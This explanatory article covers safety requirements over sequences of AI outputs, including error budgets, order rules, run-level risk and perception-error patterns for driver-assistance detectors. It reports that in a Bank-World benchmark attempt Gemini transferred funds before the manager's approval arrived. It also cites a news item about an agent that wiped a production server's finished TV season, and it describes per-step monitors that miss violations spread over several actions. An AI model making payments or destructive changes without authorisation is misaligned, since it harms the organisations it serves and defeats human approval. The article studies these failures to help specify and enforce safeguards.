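# Setting AI safety requirements over sequences of outputs

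## What a requirement over a sequence says

A safety requirement for an AI system states what the system must do, or must never do, for people to accept the risk of using it. Many AI systems produce outputs one after another. A driver-assistance system processes camera frames, a chatbot sends replies, and an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) makes tool calls. Each output is a step. A complete episode, such as a drive, a conversation or a task, is a run, and the record of its steps is a trace.

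The simplest kind of requirement applies to each step separately. For example, the system must get each frame right 93% of the time. A sequence requirement applies to steps together. It may cap the errors in a short stretch of the run, specify the order in which events must happen, or limit the chance that anything goes wrong during a run.

The figure of 93% comes from a real specification in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which documents an emergency brake called SMIRK. SMIRK is a research prototype and runs only in a simulator. Radar detects objects ahead of the car. Once an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network processes the camera images, ten per second, to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. The network has to identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres, and it may miss at most 7% of them within 50 metres. *Guidance on the Assurance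 of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a manual for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, gives 0.93 in an example of a performance requirement. The SMIRK team adopted this number and then checked that it suited their system.

A rate of correct steps doesn't fit well for an agent that reads a company's mail and pays its invoices, since all the harm may come from one wrong payment. The table gives possible requirements for both systems. All its figures are illustrative except the 93%, which is real.

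| Kind of requirement | Pedestrian detector, 10 frames per second | Agent that reads mail and makes payments |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step | Each frame is right 93% of the time | Each tool call is one the agent has permission to make |
| Error budget | At most one miss in any five consecutive frames | At most two malformed calls in any 50 calls |
| Order or history | No braking unless the radar has already reported an object on a collision course | No payment without earlier approval of that amount |
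| Run-level risk | At most 1 drive in 100,000 includes a failure to brake for a pedestrian | At most 1 task in 10,000 includes an unapproved payment |

### Error budgets

Write 1 for a frame in which the detector finds the pedestrian and 0 for a frame in which it misses. Two detectors watch the same pedestrian for two seconds:

- Detector A: 11110111101111011110
- Detector B: 11111111000011111111

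Both detectors miss 4 frames out of 20. Their per-step error rate, the share of wrong steps regardless of order, is therefore 20%, and any per-step requirement that one meets, the other meets too. But Detector A finds the pedestrian again in the next frame after every miss, while Detector B loses the pedestrian for four frames in a row. At 70 km/h, the top speed in SMIRK's specification, the car travels nearly eight metres during those four frames.

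An error budget distinguishes the two detectors. It limits the number or share of errors within a window, which is a fixed number of consecutive steps or a fixed length of time. The budget in the table allows at most one miss in any five consecutive frames. Detector A meets it, with exactly one miss in every five consecutive frames, but Detector B breaks it at the tenth frame, its second miss. "Any" means that the windows overlap. If the count restarted every five frames, 11110 followed by 01111 would pass despite having two consecutive misses.

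Ranking systems by their per-step rate can even put them in the wrong order. A detector that produced 11111111100011111111 would be right 85% of the time, against 80% for Detector A, but would exceed a budget that Detector A stays within. SMIRK's specification sets a budget over five-frame sequences as well as per-frame limits.

### Rules about order and history

The agent may fail without taking any step that is wrong on its own. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on the workflows of a simulated bank, includes a task in which the agent must get a manager's approval before it transfers funds. In one attempt, Google's Gemini had approval for 43,650 dollars and then found evidence that the right amount was 51,800. It submitted a new request, saw that the request was still pending, and transferred the 51,800 dollars anyway. The manager approved that amount about three minutes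 after the transfer, and the attempt scored zero.

In another attempt, which scored full marks, Gemini received approval for 51,800 dollars at 09:34:52, read it, and made the transfer at 09:39:59. Both traces contain the manager's approval for 51,800 dollars and a transfer of that amount, and they differ only in the order of events. A checker that looked only at the transfer would therefore find no error in either trace.

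Some rules forbid a step because of an earlier one. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. A machine with two states can enforce this rule. It starts in a "no file read yet" state, where it allows every operation. The first file read moves it to a second state, where it rejects any send. The machine needs only one bit of memory to track its state. A check that looks at each step without that bit cannot enforce the rule, because reading and sending are both allowed on their own.

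*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) collects four cases of this sort for agents:

- a refund without the policy check that should come first
- a change to a file after an anti-money-laundering check has frozen it
- a third transfer where the rule allows two
- a message sent after the agent has read untrusted content, with no fresh confirmation

The researchers built the traces so that every call in them also occurs in some trace that obeys the rules. A guard that checks one call at a time therefore misses all four violations. The third case is a cap on a count, like an error budget, except that no individual transfer is an error.

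Constructed examples do not show how much a per-step check misses in ordinary work. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran an agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. Their main example is an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. A language model then judged each action with no memory of the earlier ones. It caught 20 of the 38 test runs that ended in a violation and raised a false alarm on 13 of the 34 that did not. Showing the judge the three most recent actions raised the detection rate only from 53% to 58%, and also increased false alarms. These figures may somewhat understate the judge's accuracy, because the labels came mostly from rules about which tool the agent used and how sensitive the file was. Such rules cannot detect whether the agent removed the private details before sending the email.

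The mismatch between single steps and whole tasks extends beyond one experiment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. It rates monitoring during operation as the most mature way to enforce a rule, but finds that the guarantees from monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons.

### Limits on run-level risk

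An error budget or an order rule determines whether a single run passes. The remaining kind of requirement limits how often runs fail. Run-level risk is the probability that a run contains at least one violation of the safety requirement.

Aviation routinely sets requirements this way. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The chance that the system fails to confirm a sign must stay below 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. This limit covers the whole operation, however many images the camera takes. It comes from the aircraft's safety assessment, which bases the tolerable rate on the severity of a missed warning, not on the accuracy the network reaches.

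A limit of this kind needs a violation to count, so it usually rests on one of the other two. For the detector the violation might be a broken error budget, and for the agent an unapproved payment. One unapproved payment proves that the agent broke the order rule, but one unconfirmed sign does not prove that the chance of failure is above 1 in 5,000. Schneider draws a related distinction between policies that each run satisfies or breaks by itself and policies that concern a whole set of runs. Whether a program leaks information from one variable to another, for instance, depends partly on what would have happened in other runs, and no mechanism that watches a single run can enforce a ban on such leaks exactly. A limit on run-level risk also concerns a set of runs, so only many runs, or a calculation about them, can support it.

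### Two formulas for independent errors

The calculation is easy when errors are independent, meaning that the chance of an error at one step does not depend on whether other steps were wrong. Let $p$ be the chance of an error at each step. The chance that $n$ steps contain no error is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

because the chances of being right at each step multiply. Suppose the mail agent goes wrong on 1% of its tool calls and a task takes 50 calls. The chance of a task without any error is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 0.61. Roughly four tasks in ten contain at least one error, from an agent that is right 99% of the time. If every error counts as a violation, that 0.39 is the run-level risk.

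An error budget tolerates some errors, so it needs the chance of at least $m$ errors in $n$ steps. This is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ errors}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term covers one possible number of errors, $k$. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to place $k$ errors among $n$ steps, and the rest of the term is the probability of any one such placement. For example, suppose a detector has a constant 7% chance of missing each frame, independently of the others. In a window of five frames, the chance of no miss is 0.93 to the power 5, about 0.696, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.07 × 0.93 to the power 4, about 0.262. The chance of two or more misses is therefore about 0.042, or one window in 24. SMIRK's specification allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss, so this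 detector would exceed the limit by a factor of about four.

Both formulas can be badly wrong when errors cluster. For example, a dark coat at dusk can cause errors in ten frames in a row. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor early error by an agent can cascade into actions with serious effects.

### When a violation shows

Detector B exceeded its budget at the tenth frame. Gemini broke the approval rule at 09:38:59, and the approval came only afterwards. Each requirement failed at a definite step, and nothing that happened later could reverse the failure.

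Computer scientists use the word "safety" for this feature. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as the set of infinite sequences of states that satisfy it. (If a run ends, they extend it by repeating its last state forever.) A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning whose every possible continuation also violates it. One of their examples is first come, first served, an order rule much like the rule about approvals, which is violated when a request is served while an earlier one is still waiting. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, says that if a run violates a safety property, one can point to the place where it did.

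The counterpart of a safety property is a liveness property, which some continuation can still satisfy after any finite beginning. An example is "The detector eventually recognises the pedestrian". However long the detector has failed, it might succeed in the next frame, so the requirement is not violated even if the car hits the pedestrian. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. "The detector recognises the pedestrian within half a second" is violated once half a second passes without recognition. Schneider makes the same point about access to a shared resource, where a rule against endless waiting is a safety property only if it sets a maximum wait.

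A limit on a long-run average has the same defect as "eventually", although it looks stricter. Suppose the requirement is that the share of missed frames, taken over an infinite run, settles at 7% or less. If the detector misses its first 1,000 frames (100 seconds) and then makes no further mistakes, the share of misses drops to 7% after another 13,286 frames, about 22 minutes, and keeps falling towards zero. A longer streak of misses would need a longer recovery, but an infinite run always has time for one. No finite trace can therefore break the requirement. A finite trace cannot establish it either, since endless misses might follow a perfect start.

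Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, show that no finite number of observations can rule out a claim that average response time is at least, or at most, a given value. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) extends the result to every quantity that stays the same when a finite beginning is added to or removed from the sequence. Given assumptions about how errors arise, statistics can make a claim about an average implausible, but this is weaker than identifying the step at which a rule was broken.

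A long-run average can hold while bad behaviour lasts for arbitrarily long stretches, so the usual repair is to add a window. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) studies objectives under which the average has to recover within a bounded number of steps. However, Gaba's definition exempts a finite initial part of the run without limiting its length. As with the long-run average, no finite trace can then refute the objective, because any bad stretch so far might belong to the exempt part. An engineer who wants to exempt a detector's first moments after start-up therefore has to say how many frames are exempt. A finite trace can violate even an average if the requirement fixes the number of frames. For example, a limit on misses of "at most 7% of the first 1,000 frames" allows 70 misses, and the 71st violates it.

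## Deciding which errors can be tolerated, and in what pattern

An error budget makes sense only if the system can recover from an error before harm occurs. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame gets another image a tenth of a second later, when the car has barely moved. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, the harm is immediate. The safety requirements can therefore allow some missed frames, but they need to forbid wrong payments at every step.

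ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the time from when a fault occurs to the earliest moment a hazardous event could follow. The vehicle must detect the fault and react within this interval. In *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault begins but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a collision-hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance and relative speed, with a threshold that marks the start of the hazardous event in each driving situation.

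### Low-stakes and irreversible errors

Some systems take days to recover from an error instead of fractions of a second. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. The period has to be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system. Retraining lets the system recover from errors, as the next frame does for the detector.

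The formal version uses two quantities. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that a single output can make to the expected outcome, and let $k$ be the number of steps before retraining on the latest data takes effect. Over $T$ steps, the system should do worse than an aligned one (one that acts as people want) by at most a constant multiple of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the permitted loss per step shrinks the longer the system runs. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this form for simple (convex) training problems. For neural networks, Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect something similar.

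The bound is useful only if $\rho k$, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with what is at stake. Suppose an agent files 1,000 emails between retrainings and each misfiled email wastes at most a minute of someone's time. Then $\rho k$ is about 17 hours of office work, which a company can tolerate. If the same agent can also make a payment of 50,000 dollars, $\rho$ is at least 50,000 dollars, and so is $\rho k$, however often the agent is retrained.

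A sequence of outputs can be unsafe even when the stakes at each step are small. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and argues that AI could still do great damage there if humans could not understand the steps. An error budget therefore works only if someone can recognise and count the errors.

Irreversible steps seem to be a small share of what agents do. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Anthropic had to judge each call in isolation, so the figure leaves out harm that builds up over several reversible calls.

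Whether a step can be undone depends partly on the safeguards around it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. Such a deletion can be undone if there is a separate backup. A bank that holds each payment for an hour gives people time to cancel a wrong one. Where no such safeguard is possible, the error budget is zero, and something has to check each step before it takes effect.

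### Errors that matter only in some situations

Many recoverable errors would do no harm even if the system never corrected them. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of perception systems with labelled recordings of real traffic and calculated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds chosen for the study.

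Duration alone does not make an error dangerous. In one recording, the system failed to detect a real car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The braking needed to avoid it peaked at 2.4 m/s², a little more than comfortable braking, and fell to zero as both vehicles came to a stop. In another, the system detected a nonexistent car for 19 seconds. Responding to it would have required braking of no more than 1.6 m/s² in any frame, but would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h over the whole episode. These calculations help rank errors, but they do not show what a car would have done, because no car acted on the faulty output.

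*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of an intersection without traffic lights. In 9,661 of them, the simulated cars acted on injected perception errors. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles and delayed data all raised the odds of a collision. One kind of drift in the perceived positions brought vehicles closer together without a statistically significant rise in collisions. A single limit on all perception errors would not distinguish this drift from the errors that raised the odds of a collision.

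### Hazardous misperception patterns

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for working out which sequences of errors are dangerous and how often each can be tolerated. The method is a template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It connects a limit on crashes to the error rate of one perception component.

Its central idea is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving situation where a wrong move by the car would lead to a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would cause that move. For example, a car is waiting to turn left while another car approaches. If the detector misses the oncoming car for several frames, the system may begin the turn. The same misses do not count as hazardous in situations where they could not lead to a crash.

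The engineers start with a limit on the probability of a crash due to misperception. They treat this limit as a risk budget and divide it among the patterns:

$$\gamma_{\text{total}} \ge \gamma_{\text{rest}} + \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \dots$$

Simple addition works because the patterns do not overlap. If two situations can occur together, their combination is treated as a separate pattern. The term $\gamma_{\text{rest}}$ covers crashes that fit no listed pattern. To estimate it, Salay and colleagues suggest using a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. This estimate assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers.

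The share for each pattern is the product of three factors:

- **Exposure:** the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving ends the situation in question
- **Misperception rate:** the probability that a dangerous sequence of errors occurs in that situation
- **Crash rate:** the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash

Exposure can change which errors deserve attention. With the probability of perception failure fixed, for example at 1 in 1,000, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) finds that failures on open road cause more harm than failures at intersections when speed is high, and less when speed is low.

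Engineers can use the template to derive limits for the detector from an acceptable crash probability, or to calculate a bound on crashes from the detector's test results. The worked example in *The missing link* starts from test results.

### Why 14 misses are dangerous

In the example, a car approaches a stopped car in a small city, in clear summer daylight. A detector called PointPillars processes ten laser scans, or frames, per second to find objects. The car travels at up to 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. It normally brakes at a comfortable 2.01 m/s² and stops four metres short of the obstacle. Braking from top speed takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. In an emergency the car can brake at 2.86 m/s².

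Suppose the system loses track of the stopped car partway through the approach, assumes the road is clear and accelerates. Salay and colleagues combined a physical calculation with simulation to find the shortest interruption of braking that makes a crash unavoidable. It lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car.

At that distance, comfortable braking has slowed the car to about 7.9 m/s. If it then accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s and covers just over four metres. About 15.5 metres remain, almost exactly the distance it needs to stop from that speed under emergency braking.

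At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to 5 frames. The detector's output reaches the brakes through a tracker, which drops an object only after 9 consecutive misses. A crash therefore becomes unavoidable only after 14 consecutive misses, 9 before braking stops and 5 more after that. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) similarly allow a detector one miss in five frames because a later component ignores changes that last a single frame.

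The dangerous pattern is therefore 14 or more misses, consecutive or not, in an approach of at most 55 frames. This gives an error budget of 13 misses per approach, nearly a quarter of the frames in the longest one.

The sum of 9 and 5 assumes that the system responds as soon as the detector finds the car again, which may be optimistic. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway simulations in which the vehicle ahead vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds. Collisions followed in 27.3% of the runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began an average of 0.6 seconds later than normal. With a delay like that, fewer than 14 misses would be enough to cause a crash.

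### From miss rates to a crash probability

Salay and colleagues expected the detector to do worse in crowded scenes, those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, so they tested these separately. For each kind of scene, they measured how often the detector missed the car ahead and added a margin for sampling error, at 99% confidence. They then assumed that misses are independent and used the binomial formula to calculate the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames.

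| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Margin for sampling error | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate, $p$ | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.06 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | $1.12 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.86 \times 10^{-5}$ |

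The contributions add up to $9.98 \times 10^{-5}$, or about one approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues cautiously set the crash rate to 1, which assumes that every approach with 14 misses ends in a crash. For exposure, they assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The approaching car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 (0.0022) ends an approach. The product of the three factors is $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

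Crowded scenes account for 89% of this figure, even though the detector missed cars slightly less often in them, in about 3 of 67 frames. The bound is high because the team tested so few crowded frames that the margin is larger than the measured miss rate. Without the margins, the chance of 14 misses would be $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ in crowded scenes and $6.0 \times 10^{-7}$ elsewhere. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the overall figure would have been nine times lower, at about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$, with no change to the detector.

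More testing could also have raised the figure. The margin relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses in the sample. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence level puts the upper bound on the miss rate in crowded scenes at about 0.154. The chance of 14 misses is then about 0.036, and the overall figure rises to roughly $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$, sixteen times the published figure.

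### From a probability per state to a rate per hour

A crash probability of $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per state is not negligible, because a state is a snapshot of the car and its surroundings, and the example has ten per second. An hour of driving has 36,000 states, so the bound amounts to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. Counting intersections gives the same answer, because at 40 km/h the car passes 80 of them in an hour, each with a crash probability of about 1 in 10,000.

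*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) puts the benchmark for human drivers at one severe accident per 100,000 hours. The upper bound for stopped cars alone is about 800 times higher, though the car would not necessarily crash that often, because the calculation deliberately overstates some of the factors. The comparison shows that nobody can judge a risk budget without knowing its unit.

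Using a per-frame probability as a per-approach probability can also make the calculation wrong. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reused the stopped-car example with a camera-based detector and a different dataset. They assumed that any missed stopped car leads to a crash and used the per-frame miss rate, about 0.23, as the chance of a crash per approach. This gave $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ crashes per state, or 18 per hour.

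The result is not an upper bound, although the assumption looks cautious. If one missed frame were enough to cause a crash, nearly every 55-frame approach would end in one. Even if it took 14 misses to create danger, a detector that misses 23% of frames would reach that number in roughly 40% of such approaches, assuming the misses are independent.

### When the detector misses the same car every time

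Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate to assume that misses are independent for typical cars, but they doubt that this holds for unusual ones. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss that car in all later frames too. In that case, the chance of at least 14 misses over a full-length approach is 1, instead of about 1 in 10,000.

If the detector never recognises one in every 10,000 stopped cars, the overall figure doubles to about $4.4 \times 10^{-7}$ per state. At one in every 1,000, it is $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$, or about 0.09 crashes per hour.

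Long misses occur with this type of detector. Popov and colleagues trained PointPillars on another dataset and estimated that its misses lasted, on average, between a handful of frames and about 50. If each frame had an independent 6.7% chance of a miss, the average miss would last barely more than one frame. The duration of a miss made almost no difference to safety in their model of accidents, but this is not evidence that long misses are harmless, because in that model an overlooked hazard is equally likely to cause an accident however long the miss lasts.

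Another simplification works in the opposite direction. The tracker drops the car only after nine consecutive misses, but the formula counts any 14 misses. If misses were independent, nine in a row would occur in only about one approach in 10 million, even at a miss rate of 0.110, whereas the table gives a chance of about 1 in 500 for the dangerous pattern. The published bound is therefore much too high for cars that the detector misses only at random, and much too low for cars that it never recognises.

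The measured miss rate does not show whether the misses are spread across all cars or concentrated in some of them. A rate of 5.2% could mean that the detector has a 5.2% chance of missing any car in any frame, in which case 14 misses would occur in about 6 of every 10 million full-length approaches. It could also mean that the detector always misses 5.2% of cars and always finds the rest, in which case one approach in 19 would be dangerous. To tell these cases apart, testers have to follow the same car from frame to frame.

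## Writing an error budget over a window of frames

Testers can check a budget such as "at most 13 misses in 55 frames" by following each car from frame to frame. Engineers must first decide what counts as a miss, where a window may begin, and whether all windows must comply or only most. These choices affect which detectors pass.

### What to count

SMIRK's testers compare the box the detector draws around a pedestrian with the true box from the simulator. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. A result of 0.5 or more counts as a correct detection, and a lower result counts as a false positive. A frame counts as a miss only if the detector draws no box at all, so a badly placed box does not use up any of the budget. This makes sense for an emergency brake because, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* points out, braking is the right response to a pedestrian in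 the car's path even if the box fits poorly. A car that had to steer around the pedestrian would need a stricter definition.

SMIRK's specification also assumes that at most one pedestrian is present, so the number of faulty frames equals the number of times the detector misses that pedestrian. Suppose instead that ten people are in view and the detector misses each of them in 1% of frames, independently. About 9.6% of frames then contain a miss, and a budget on faulty frames might fail a detector that never loses anyone for long. A budget that pools all ten people could pass a detector that always sees nine of them and never sees the tenth, because it is right 90% of the time. A separate budget for each person avoids both problems. Gauerhof and colleagues set a budget of this kind, allowing at most one missed frame in five for any object. Testers then need video with labels that identify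 the same person in every frame.

### Misses in total or in a row

Window budgets come from real-time computing, where a task such as calculating a steering command repeats many times a second and has a deadline each time. In 1995 Hamdaoui and Ramanathan published a scheduling method for streams of tasks with "(m,k)-firm" deadlines, which limit the misses in any k consecutive tasks. *(m,k)-firm constraints and DBP scheduling* (2008) gives an exact test of whether a schedule can meet such limits. In *Weakly hard real-time systems* (2001), Bernat, Burns and Llamosí introduced the term "weakly hard", now the usual name for systems that may miss a clearly specified number of deadlines. They defined four constraints and worked out when one is harder to satisfy than another.

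*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) restates the four constraints. They apply to a detector if a hit means a frame in which it finds the pedestrian. In the table, 1 is a hit and 0 is a miss.

| Constraint on any window of k frames | Example for five frames | Repeating pattern that only just passes |
|---|---|---|
| At most m misses | At most one miss | 11110 |
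| At least h hits | At least four hits | 11110 |
| At most m misses in a row | No two misses in a row | 10 |
| At least h hits in a row | Two hits in a row somewhere in the window | 1100 |

The examples in the top two rows are the same rule in different words. The other two are much looser, and a detector can satisfy either while missing half of all frames. Vreman and colleagues say that one constraint dominates another if every sequence that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. "At most one miss in any five frames" dominates both looser rules.

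The right constraint depends on what the rest of the system does with the detector's output. The tracker in the stopped-car example drops an object after nine consecutive misses, so a limit on consecutive misses would keep it from losing the car. A program that estimates a pedestrian's speed from two successive images needs consecutive hits. A limit on the total number of misses suits cases where each miss adds to the harm.

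The effect of a miss also depends on how the system responds to it. Vreman and colleagues distinguish controllers that repeat their last command after a missed deadline from controllers that send a zero command, because the same pattern of misses can affect the machine differently in each case. Similarly, a tracker may keep a lost pedestrian at the last known position or treat the road as clear. An error budget that is safe with one response may be unsafe with the other, so the requirement should state which response it assumes.

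The notation can mislead because some authors count misses and others count hits. In *SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020), the pair (2, 5) means at most two misses in five. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026), the same pair means at least two hits in five, which allows up to three misses. Stating the requirement in words avoids the confusion.

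### How long the window is and where it starts

A limit of 20% misses means little without a window length. One miss in any five frames, two in any ten and 20 in any 100 all allow a 20% miss rate, but the shortest window is the strictest. The 100-frame budget permits 20 misses in a row, which last two seconds at ten frames per second. A car at 70 km/h travels 39 metres in that time.

The frame rate matters for the same reason. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote their one-in-five rule for a camera that takes 30 images per second, while SMIRK's camera takes 10. When the detector misses a single frame, the gap between the good frames on either side is 0.07 seconds at the faster rate and 0.2 seconds at the slower one. At 70 km/h, the car covers 1.3 metres in the shorter gap and 3.9 metres in the longer one. SMIRK's specification states the frame rate, so a reader can convert the budget into time.

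The budgets so far use sliding windows, with a new window starting at every frame. With back-to-back windows, a limit of 13 misses per 55 frames would allow 26 misses in a row across a boundary, more than the 14 that made a crash unavoidable in the stopped-car example. A team that can only count misses in back-to-back windows can cut the budget to six per window, because any 55 consecutive frames overlap at most two windows and so contain at most 12 misses.

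### Every window or a share of them

Gauerhof and colleagues' rule allows no exceptions, so a single bad window breaks it. SMIRK's specification requires compliance in 99% of windows, which is easier for a neural network to achieve. However, the 99% requirement doesn't limit how the bad windows are distributed among pedestrians.

Suppose a detector watches 100 pedestrians for 55 frames each. Each sequence contains 51 sliding windows of five frames, for a total of 5,100, and 1% of that is 51. If the detector misses one pedestrian in every frame and detects the other 99 in every frame, it has exactly 51 bad windows. It meets the requirement, even though the car would not brake for that one pedestrian.

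A better way to allow exceptions is to count whole approaches. For example, the requirement could be that in at least 9,999 of 10,000 approaches, every five-frame window contains at most one miss. This limits run-level risk, with a violation being any approach that breaks the window budget. It tolerates rare failures, but a single pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame uses up the entire allowance for 10,000 approaches.

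### Proving that a system is safe within its budget

If a budget holds in every window, engineers can sometimes prove that the whole system stays safe indefinitely. The program SAW searches for such proofs. The user supplies the equations of motion, the control rule, the time between control updates, the set of safe states and a budget of at most m missed deadlines in any K updates. After a missed deadline, the system applies no control until the next update.

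In the worked example, a controller has to keep two quantities between −3 and 3. They behave like the position and speed of an object that the controller pushes back towards zero. The controller recalculates the push every 0.2 seconds and may miss two deadlines in any five. Both quantities start between −1 and 1. SAW proceeds in four steps:

1. It divides the safe region into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, 2,500 in all.
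2. For each cell, it calculates which cells the system could reach by the next update, once with the push and once without. The calculation may include cells that the system cannot actually reach, but it never leaves out one that it can.
3. It follows these links for five updates through every pattern with at most two misses, 16 of the 32 possible patterns. It discards any cell from which some pattern might lead out of the safe region, and 1,908 cells remain.
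4. It discards any remaining cell from which five updates might end in a discarded cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. This leaves 1,622 cells.

From any of these 1,622 cells, the system stays in the safe region for five updates and ends in another of the 1,622. The same argument then applies to every later set of five updates. The cells cover all the permitted starting states, so the system is safe under its budget. The proof took 73 seconds.

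SAW proved safety in all six examples that Huang and colleagues tried, in times from five seconds to about 12 minutes, while an earlier method of theirs proved none. In one example the proof failed with 15 divisions per variable but succeeded with 100, so a failed proof does not show that a system is unsafe. A proof can also fail unnecessarily because Step 3 restarts its count every five updates and so covers some patterns that a sliding budget forbids, such as four misses in a row across a boundary. Covering these extra patterns keeps the proof sound.

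The method does not scale easily. None of the six examples has more than two variables, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Six variables with 50 divisions each would need more than 15 billion cells.

### When the errors fall inside the window

Two windows with the same number of errors can differ in risk. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, prove a result for a car that must keep a minimum distance from pedestrians. Let $h$ be the distance the car has to spare. A number $r$ measures how well each steering or braking command protects that distance, and the distance to spare after the command is at least

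$$\mu h + c\,r$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\mu$ is between 0 and 1. A step is good if $r$ is at least a chosen value $\delta$, and bad otherwise. The controller keeps $r$ from falling below $-\bar\nu$ even in a bad step. If at most $M$ of the $W$ steps in a window are bad, a car that starts the window safely also ends it safely, provided that

$$\bar\nu \le \frac{\mu^M\,(1-\mu^{W-M})}{1-\mu^M}\,\delta$$

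The effect of each step shrinks by a factor of $\mu$ at every later step, so recent errors do the most damage. The proof therefore assumes that all the bad steps come last. For illustration, if $\mu = 0.9$ and two steps in ten are bad, $\bar\nu$ can be at most 2.4 times $\delta$. If the two bad steps always came first, the limit would be 7.0 times $\delta$. With three bad steps at the end, it falls to 1.4 times $\delta$. Limiting the number of errors therefore protects the car only if the severity of each error is also limited.

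The result covers only the end of the window, so a car that starts with no distance to spare could come too close partway through if the bad steps came first. In the hardest simulations, where the pedestrian's position was uncertain by five metres, 94–96% of 300 trials were free of collisions. Chang and colleagues count bad control steps, so their budget does not directly give the number of frames a detector may miss.

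### Why a neural detector is harder to guarantee

In a real-time system, a program called a scheduler decides which task runs when. If a control task has used up its permitted misses, the scheduler can run it ahead of everything else. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) notes that window budgets of this kind ultimately rely on a scheduler that enforces deadlines, but a scheduler cannot make a neural network recognise a pedestrian. The system's clock also shows when a deadline has passed, while there may be nothing to show that the detector has missed someone.

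For a detector, a proof like SAW's therefore shows only that the car is safe if the detector stays within the budget. Tests have to establish how often it does.

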